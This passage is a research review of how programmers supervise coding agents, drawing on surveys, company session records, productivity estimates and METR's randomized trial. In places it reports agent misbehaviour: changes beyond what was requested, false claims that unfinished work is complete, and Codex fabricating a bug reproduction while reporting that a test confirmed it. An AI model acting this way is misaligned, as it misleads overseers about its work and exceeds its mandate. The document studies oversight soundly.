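The survey also tried, as few others have, to measure reliance by how unwilling people are to work without AI. The median participant claimed they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep access. METR considers this weak evidence. A model had estimated the salaries from participants' employers and locations, and some participants named sums larger than their entire estimated pay. METR suggests that a future survey make the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

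### Planning and supervision in 2025

These surveys measure usage and gains but give little detail about how people work. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced programmers using agents on their own tasks and surveyed another 99 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). They defined "experienced" as having at least three years of professional programming. The median was nine years among those observed and ten among those surveyed. The title refers to "vibe coding", Karpathy's name for accepting AI-written code without reading it.

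Each of the 13 participants shared their screen and thought aloud for 45 minutes, then gave a 30-minute interview. They used Claude Code, Cursor and similar tools, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Huang and colleagues finished in October, before the change that Willison dates to Claude Opus 4.5.

Eleven of the 13 participants were building something new, and all eleven controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two participants had plans of 70 steps or more but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The typical participant gave the agent about two steps per prompt.

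One programmer, for example, wanted users of a labelling tool to be able to score an item by hovering over it and pressing a key from 1 to 4. The prompt described this behaviour, named the part of the screen to ignore for now, and listed three steps: change the data type, add the key bindings, and draw the score. It also named the existing function that should handle the keys, which would discourage the agent from writing its own. It ended by telling the agent to do only the first step.

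The programmers supervised the agent differently depending on how well they knew the field. Nine were working in their own area of expertise and read every change carefully. Three were on unfamiliar ground and let the agent lead the implementation. They watched its decisions, tested the program on screen, and refused some of the software packages it tried to install, but did not necessarily read its code. The last participant was restructuring an unfamiliar project and wrote the code by hand, using the agent only for explanations.

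The programmers who understood the code least also read the least of it. This makes sense for them, because reading code in an unfamiliar field is slow and a newcomer may not recognise a fault anyway. As a result, design faults were probably most likely to get through where nobody present could have spotted them.

Of the nine programmers who read everything, five made corrections by telling the agent what to change, which kept those corrections in the conversation where the model could use them later. The other four edited the code themselves, which one of them found quicker than explaining everything again. A count of manual edits would therefore miss the corrections the first five made through the agent.

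The 99 survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, on average. They nevertheless rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6. Huang and colleagues also collected the tasks that respondents described as suitable or unsuitable for agents. The table shows how many people mentioned each.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
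|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Refactoring in general (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 18 | 3 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Producing finished code without any checking | 5 | 23 |
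| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human decisions | 0 | 12 |

Most respondents did not mention most tasks, so a score of 0 to 12 leaves the views of the other 87 people unknown. Even so, respondents clearly tended to find agents good at work that somebody had already specified and poor at work that depended on knowing the project or the business. One said that agents often wrote custom code for functions that already existed in standard libraries, which is the same fault as the duplicate `toCents` in the invented shop. The discount itself is business logic, since somebody has to decide, for instance, whether a cancelled order counts towards the ten.

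Respondents disagreed most about planning. Some would never let an agent design a system. Others, including some who wanted to keep every decision, used agents to question a plan, find gaps in it or diagram the existing architecture. Programmers can do this without handing over the design, so the 13 favourable mentions of planning do not necessarily mean that 13 people delegated it.

The rule about large tasks had exceptions. One observed programmer moved a project to React, a library for building web pages, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and did not think the team had found any bugs since. Huang and colleagues suspect it helped that React is so widely used and that earlier code provided a structure to follow.

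### Autonomy and intervention in 2026

A year later, Wu and colleagues, mostly at North Carolina State University, asked 203 agent users to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Testing received a 4 or 5 from 53% of respondents, documentation from 51%, security and compliance from 39%, and planning from 34%. But respondents disagreed widely about every activity. For example, 12% supervised agents closely even on tests, and 13% let them plan independently.

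Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to analyze why the ratings differed. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Some people gave agents more autonomy across activities than others did, and everyone tended to give more autonomy for tests than for planning.

This result means that a general list of safe and unsafe activities would be a poor guide to what any particular programmer delegates. Programmers may still consider what kind of task they are handing over. The remaining 70% includes each person's own pattern, along with measurement error. If one programmer trusts agents with tests but not documentation and another does the reverse, both care about the activity, but their preferences cancel out in the average.

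An earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers found that the task mattered more. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked the developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI. They would accept less when they were responsible for the outcome and more when the task was demanding. Developers with more AI experience or a greater tolerance for risk would also accept more. But the autonomy people say they would accept may differ from what they grant in practice. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more once people are at work, and many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, whatever the task.

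Programmers also chose not to delegate some work. In the 2026 survey, 59% worked without an agent when that would be faster or easier, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

While an agent worked, 57% of respondents watched its output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), followed by an unsuitable or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command or modify a file it shouldn't have touched. Invented names and broken syntax are not among the main reasons, which fits the accounts of Karpathy and others.

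People wanted agents to pause where agents had previously gone wrong. Among those who had stepped in because of a misunderstanding, 66% wanted the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had stopped an agent for taking too much time or money, 63% wanted a warning about overruns, compared with 20% of the others.

### What careful readers of code let through

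A diff shows what an agent has written, but not everything it has done. In the invented shop, an agent asked to correct a price might first open the file that holds the password for the payment service. The diff would show just the new price, so the programmer could object only when the agent asked permission to open the file.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 of 202 respondents carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without a close look, and 36% did so for access to the internet and other outside services.

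Nearly three-quarters of respondents had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of those, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. People who granted agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards.

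Some of this behaviour may be reasonable, since a programmer who has approved the same harmless command fifty times has little reason to study it again. Wu and colleagues did not ask whether people had already set up lists of permitted actions, which would leave them only unusual requests to approve. They did find that people who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

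Careful code review therefore doesn't show that a team is supervising its agents safely. Only 20% of the respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents had done, so most would have had trouble reconstructing an action that didn't change the code.

### Less work that is still tiring

Most respondents in the 2026 survey thought agents had reduced their workload (83%) and the mental effort their tasks required (72%), but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five activities this demanding.

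The activities respondents found most tiring were understanding code they had not written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Reviewing colleagues' code has always involved some of this, but the volume is new, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produced.

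Most of the faults people described were ones a compiler would accept. Of the respondents, 41% said agents often overcomplicated solutions, and 39% said they often produced plausible but incorrect output. Over time, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Comparing the 39% with Stack Overflow's 66% for almost-right answers in 2025 doesn't show that the problem shrank, because the surveys asked different questions. Stack Overflow asked which problems frustrated people, and even a rare fault can be very frustrating, while Wu and colleagues asked how often a problem occurred.

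Some people dealt with the load by lowering their standards. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was stronger among people who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, and among those who felt pressure to keep up with others. Wu and colleagues cannot tell which came first, because tired programmers may approve unclear code, but approving a lot of it also gives them more to worry about.

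The survey also included an open question about what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy. In two-thirds of the 175 usable answers, respondents asked for reliability, such as an agent that checks its own work or understands the project. In 59%, they asked for something that would help even when the agent failed: a record of what it did and why, limits on what it could touch, or a way to undo its changes. One respondent wanted it to be hard for an agent to cause a large failure that nobody notices. A better model would make such failures less common, but programmers would still need to find and reverse those that remained.

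### A change over the year or different samples

The two studies took place almost exactly a year apart, and the models improved a great deal in that time. The studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show reliably whether programmers supervised agents less closely by the end.

| | Huang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August to October 2025 | August and September 2026 |
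| People | 13 observed and 99 surveyed, all with at least three years of professional programming | 203 current agent users with any amount of experience |
| Recruitment | Personal networks; GitHub users active in AI projects | LinkedIn posts and referrals; Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys |
| Reading of code | 9 of 13 carefully reviewed every change | 52% carefully reviewed most or all code |
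| Overreach | 8 of 13 said agents might do more than asked | 51% had intervened because of it |

The share who read the code falls from 69% to 52%, even though the 2026 category is looser and includes people who review most changes but not all. This might mean that programmers had begun to read less, but the 69% represents nine people in a sample of only 13. Even if Huang and colleagues had chosen the 13 at random, the true share could have been between about 42% and 87%. The participants also knew that two researchers were watching, which may have made them read more carefully than usual.

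None of the 99 respondents to Huang and colleagues' 2025 survey described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work, whereas some respondents to Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey gave agents the highest autonomy rating, even for planning. Huang and colleagues had recruited people active in AI projects, who might have been expected to be more willing to delegate. However, the difference may partly reflect the question format, because Huang and colleagues asked people to name tasks in their own words, while Wu and colleagues offered a scale. A respondent who chose "independent work" on that scale may still check the result afterwards.

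The two studies found similar preferences about which tasks to delegate. In 2025, tests and documentation were among the easiest tasks to hand over, while programmers disagreed about delegating planning. Programmers in 2026 gave AI the most autonomy on tests and documentation and the least on planning. In both years, they complained about agents that misunderstood the context or changed more than they should. The two groups were recruited so differently that they would be unlikely to agree by chance, so these preferences probably outlasted a year of better models.

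The growth in agent use is therefore much better established than any decline in supervision. To test for a decline, researchers would have to ask similar people the same questions in both years, and at least analyze separately the answers of respondents with three or more years of professional experience.

### What questionnaires cannot show

People who have stopped using agents are mostly missing from these studies. Wu and colleagues accepted only current users, and Huang and colleagues surveyed only people who had used an agent and had been active in AI projects on GitHub. If programmers who get poor results tend to stop, average satisfaction among the remaining users will rise even if no tool improves.

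AI may have written some of the survey responses. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 that were completed in under 13 minutes, although the survey takes 20 to 30. One submission they excluded later had an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Huang and colleagues had discarded five suspected AI-written responses the year before. Strict screening protects the results but may also remove a few programmers who read quickly.

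Survey answers also depend on memory. The 2025 respondents reported modifying an agent's code about half the time, but nobody had counted the tasks or the modifications, so the figure is an estimate from memory rather than a measured rate of correction.

People also cannot report faults they have missed. The 41% who often saw agents claim that unfinished work was complete had noticed that the work was unfinished. A programmer who believed every such claim would have reported no problem.

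The respondents' judgments of their projects are harder still to interpret. Many of the 65% who say that code has become more complex or bloated over time are probably right, but programs also tended to grow more complicated when people wrote every line. Finding out how much complexity agents have added would require comparing the code itself with code from similar projects that did not use agents.

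## What AI companies' records show about how programmers use agents

Companies that run coding agents have records of what people did with them, whereas surveys depend on what programmers notice and remember. Anthropic has published two large studies of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also released figures about their own staff. The companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can check very little of it. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers cannot read customers' sessions, so Claude reads and categorizes them.

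### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approve more automatically and also interrupt more, the result that Wu and colleagues cite. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

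Anthropic measured experience by use of the tool. It counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

The two rates can rise together because interruptions replace refusals. When the agent in the invented shop is about to write the discount rule into the checkout file, a programmer using manual approval can reject the edit without interrupting, while one using automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to prevent the same mistake. Experienced users may also notice sooner that an agent is going wrong, and they may give it harder tasks, which people interrupt more often.

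Part of the rise in automatic approval is probably a selection effect. People who never trusted the agent enough to let it work unsupervised may have been more likely to stop using it before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

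People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 19% had nothing to do with a mistake: in 7% people had received enough help to carry on alone, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it, so a low interruption rate can mean that the agent asked first.

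Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. It also argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. This is a convenient conclusion for a company that sells an agent, though the interruptions do show that people were watching some of the work. But experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and Anthropic has no count of the mistakes in those turns.

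Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This decline can be consistent with the customer figures because they compare newer and more experienced users over roughly the same months, while the staff figures follow one company over time, as the models improved and people learned to use them. Better models would reduce the number of interventions for everyone, and experienced users could still interrupt more than beginners.

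Anthropic also thinks that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Even the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted only a little over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose, since an agent may need only minutes for a task that would take a person hours. At that success rate, a programmer who has to check the result also has good reason to prefer smaller tasks that the model is more likely to complete.

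### Who makes the decisions

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished, while execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

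On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

This split may overstate how much control people have over design, as the invented shop shows. The programmer decides that the discount is 5%, that it starts after ten orders, and that the work is done when the website charges the right total. The agent decides which file to put the rule in. By Anthropic's definitions, the programmer has made all three planning decisions and the agent has made one execution decision, but the agent's decision causes the design fault.

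Programmers can make this kind of decision too. Most of the people Huang and colleagues observed in 2025 controlled the design, and one named the existing function the agent should extend. The average of 20% suggests that such detailed instructions are uncommon among Claude Code users as a whole, who also include lawyers, scientists and managers. The split also gives every decision equal weight, whether it takes a minute to reverse or the rest of the project will depend on it.

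A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per turn when people kept over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions. Someone who leaves the plan to Claude therefore has about twice as many actions to check each time it stops.

### Why fewer fixing sessions need not mean fewer faults

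Anthropic also classified each session by its main activity. The share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. This may be because agents had begun to write code with fewer bugs, but the share could have fallen for several other reasons.

The share of fixing sessions fell between October and April, but their number probably rose. It would have risen if total sessions grew by more than 74%, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February alone, according to Anthropic's February study.

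People also used Claude Code more for other work. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%, and operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%. Excluding these two groups, fixing fell from about 43% of the remaining sessions to about 32%. That is a drop of a quarter, while the published share of all sessions spent on fixing fell by more than 40%.

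Each session's label depends on what the person set out to do. If an agent adds a feature, breaks something, runs the tests and repairs the damage, the whole session counts as building. Two years earlier, the programmer might have pasted the error into a new chat and asked for a fix. As agents get better at repairing their own mistakes, some fixing happens in sessions with other labels instead. The study also leaves out agents that run without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. A team that gave its bug reports to a scheduled agent would therefore have fewer fixing sessions in these records, even if it had just as many bugs.

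Many faults of style and design don't lead to a fixing session for a long time, or ever. For example, nobody at the shop would ask an agent to fix the duplicate rounding function until the shop began to sell in yen. Some of the fixes were also to old code that no agent had written. The fall is consistent with programmers' accounts that they no longer had to repair obvious errors by hand, but it cannot show how many faults the agents left behind.

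### Expertise and success

The same study defines "experienced" differently, by how much each person appeared to know about the task. Claude rated this on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the person gave instructions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the other way around. A senior engineer asking a first question about the language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow.

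Anthropic then compared people doing the same kind of work, of similar value, on the same subject in the same month, and accounted for whether they worked in software.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
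| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference is between novices and people with intermediate knowledge. Experts did only slightly better than the intermediate group, but they got more work out of each prompt, with about 12 actions compared with about five for novices.

A session counted as a verified success only if the classifier labelled the person's goal as achieved and there was at least one piece of firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching pull request or explicit confirmation from the user. The low percentages therefore do not mean that most sessions failed, since many people close a session without running a test or confirming that the work succeeded.

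The measures of expertise and success partly overlap. Asking the agent to check its work makes a person look more expert and also produces the passing tests that verify a success. A person whose session goes well may also sound more knowledgeable than one confused by errors. This overlap could explain some of the gap between novices and experts, though it would not easily explain why novices gave up three times as often.

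Another problem is that Claude graded sessions in which Claude had done the work. Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as changing code had done so. Its classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions. But people did not check the success ratings, because Anthropic considers the sessions too long and complex for people to label reliably.

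A classifier that reads only the session can miss errors that the user missed. When Codex built a fake reproduction of a bug for Luu, it reported that a test confirmed its explanation. If Luu had believed it, the session would have ended with apparently firm evidence and a satisfied user. The misplaced discount rule would also count as a verified success, because the tests pass and the programmer accepts the change. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used or deleted the code.

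These limits matter most for Anthropic's claim that a background in coding is becoming less relevant. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% of those by everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software workers, and Anthropic thinks this may be partly because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they wanted. But the measure counts a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts and an engineer's change to a busy payment system as one success each. The engineer's change has to keep working alongside other people's code for years, and session records don't show whether it will.

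### Success by task at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents. It uses "researcher" for everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

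The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), covers the period up to October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

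The average covers kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is the running of a finished model for its users. Checking on training mostly involves reading measurements and reporting the findings, while changes to inference code have to fit into a large system that must stay fast and correct. The gap resembles the one in Huang and colleagues' survey, where programmers found agents good at well-defined tasks and poor at fitting code into existing projects.

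This difference also makes the rising average harder to interpret. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If three-quarters of the tasks were training checks, the agents would succeed about 66% of the time, even if they had not improved at either kind. OpenAI says the mix of tasks did change, so both better models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the rise.

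The success rates in the September report also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents succeed at 40 out of 100 tasks, fail at 40, and the classifier cannot judge the other 20, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks may well be the ones that a person would most need to check closely.

By October, agents were running for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Nobody can follow that much work as it happens, so researchers who work this way must be making most of their corrections after an agent has stopped or asked for help.

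OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, though the choice was hypothetical, like the one in METR's question about salaries. OpenAI's researchers relied heavily on agents, but in interviews they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning low-quality output.

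### What counts as work done without a person

Google DeepMind's figures, reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), show that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Measuring reliance by the share of code would therefore suggest that DeepMind had handed over most of its programming, even though AI handled only about an eighth of the changes on its own.

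Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses another definition, under which Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI, citing the paper, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure weights tasks by how long they would take people and depends partly on ratings by Claude.

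Anthropic's 26% and the 12% of changes at DeepMind that needed no human don't show that Anthropic was further ahead, because the companies could count the same work differently. If an engineer gave an agent a broad request and redirected it once, Anthropic could count the task as led by Claude, while DeepMind could count the change as one that needed a human.

### Eight times as much merged code

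Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Merged code is code that a team has accepted into a project, so this count leaves out unused drafts. Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the increase might mean for the total value of a researcher's work, which also includes thinking, writing and running experiments.

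Kwa begins with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work stays the same, and output rises to about 2.8 times its previous level (8^0.5). The gain is much smaller than eightfold because extra code adds less and less value unless the ideas and experiments that need it also increase.

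The formula assumes a certain elasticity of substitution, which is economists' measure of how easily code can replace other kinds of work. Kwa also tried other values. At a low value, researchers need code and other work together, like left and right shoes, while at a high value, more of one can largely make up for less of the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output, compared with before AI |
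|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If the elasticity is low, researchers move their time to other work as coding gets easier. To have merged eight times as much code, they would then need to produce about 23 times as much per hour of coding, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If the elasticity is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The effects almost cancel out, so the estimate stays near 2.8. Kwa notes that this is partly luck, because the cancellation works best when code output has risen about 7.4 times.

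All of this assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written before 2025. If more than half of the merged lines were padding or had little value, useful code would have increased less than fourfold, and the gain in Kwa's basic formula would fall below two.

Agents may well write longer code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers' completed pull requests added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4. With that lower figure, the gain is between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

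Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and the newer models' code did not seem much wordier. But Kwa concedes that people who produce code this fast may no longer have time to read it, so the code could become more bloated.

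Some of the code may work but matter little. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistical methods for one check. They resemble the invented shop's sales dashboard, which nobody would have built by hand. Because writing code with agents is fun, researchers may also spend more time on it than is useful.

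Kwa's central estimate, after allowing for these problems, is a gain of about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and Claude checked the mathematics but no person besides Kwa did. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent reported four times as much output. The gap between the eightfold increase in merged code and the 2.5-fold gain is probably the more useful result for other teams. Even on an estimate favourable to agents, most of the increase in merged code did not become an equal increase in useful work.

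METR later tried to measure Anthropic's progress without counting lines of code, which padding can inflate. It had extensive access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers cannot judge the conclusion for themselves.

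### Large days of work on Codex

OpenAI publishes the code of its agent Codex, so outsiders can examine at least one AI company's project directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the work that 41 core contributors did on Codex between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. For every merged pull request, three models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to write exactly the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided the hours among the days on which the contributor had worked on the change.

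In the second half of 2025, about 1% of 1,000 contributor working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. The share rose to 5% in the first quarter of 2026, soon after the November 2025 releases that led Willison to start using Claude Code every day, and to 8% in the second quarter. The share in the second quarter of 2025 was 2%, but that figure is less reliable because it represents about two of only 101 working days.

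The exact threshold is uncertain because, on the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If one model estimated 24 hours for a piece of work, another might have estimated ten. But the models mostly ranked changes by size in the same order, and Epoch used the same method for the whole period, so the growth in large days is more reliable than the number of hours.

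Epoch treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The models that made the estimates had instructions not to judge a change by its length alone, but they had to accept the merged code as it stood. If someone merged the shop agent's duplicate rounding function, its eleven lines would add to the estimated hours, since an engineer copying the change exactly would have to write them too.

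## What controlled experiments show about speed and skill

Records of what programmers did with an agent can't show how long the same work would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate this with a randomized trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, or for which tasks. With enough tasks, those where AI is allowed should be about as hard as those where it isn't, so a difference in time is probably due to the AI.

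### Slower with AI in early 2025

METR ran the best-known of these trials between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had typically programmed for over a decade and had worked on their projects for an average of five years. These projects were about ten years old and averaged over 1.1 million lines of code. Almost all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor with a built-in agent that METR offered them.

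The trial had five steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none.
4. The developer did the work while recording the screen, opened a pull request, and made any changes the reviewer asked for.
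5. The developer reported the time spent before and after review.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. On those 136 tasks, they mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they ran Cursor's agent on just over half.

On a simple average, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the coin flips had happened to give that group slightly harder tasks, judging by the forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with an equation:

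log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI tools and 0 if not. The equation in effect compares tasks with the same forecast, and β is the difference that remains. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time, which was the trial's main result. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

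Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. By that estimate, a task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 80 minutes with AI, but on average it took 119. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

These developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, both with AI and without. They were wrong only about the difference AI would make, which is hard to learn from experience because a programmer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also found the work less effortful with AI, which may have made it feel faster, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. This gap between perceived and actual speed is one reason METR doubts the large gains that people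 reported in its 2026 survey.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in a sample of the screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible took more time than they saved.

The developers spent about 9% of their time on tasks with AI checking and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting. In a task that takes 119 minutes instead of 100, that is about 11 minutes of checking and cleanup and five of waiting. Without the checking and cleanup, the task would still have taken about 8% longer than by hand, so that work accounts for a large part of the slowdown but not all of it.

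Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. Every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes. Three-quarters read every line. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and wrote the code by hand, so a count of corrections in the finished code would not include that hour.

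Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so probably used it when it didn't help. Its output was also unreliable. The projects were large and complex, and the developers already knew them very well. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer said that AI did not pick the right place to make an edit. Another knew that a strange-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, and found this hard to explain to a model.

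AI helped more with unfamiliar work. A developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when somebody saves or shares a change) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Although the agent in the invented shop missed `toCents`, another developer learned from Cursor that the project already had a helper function for a certain kind of test.

The evidence about practice with the tool is much weaker. Developers who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours had an estimated speedup of roughly zero, based on only two people. At first, only one developer seemed to have that much experience, and their speedup of about 25% with AI suggested that practice helps. Then a second developer, who was slower with AI, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial.

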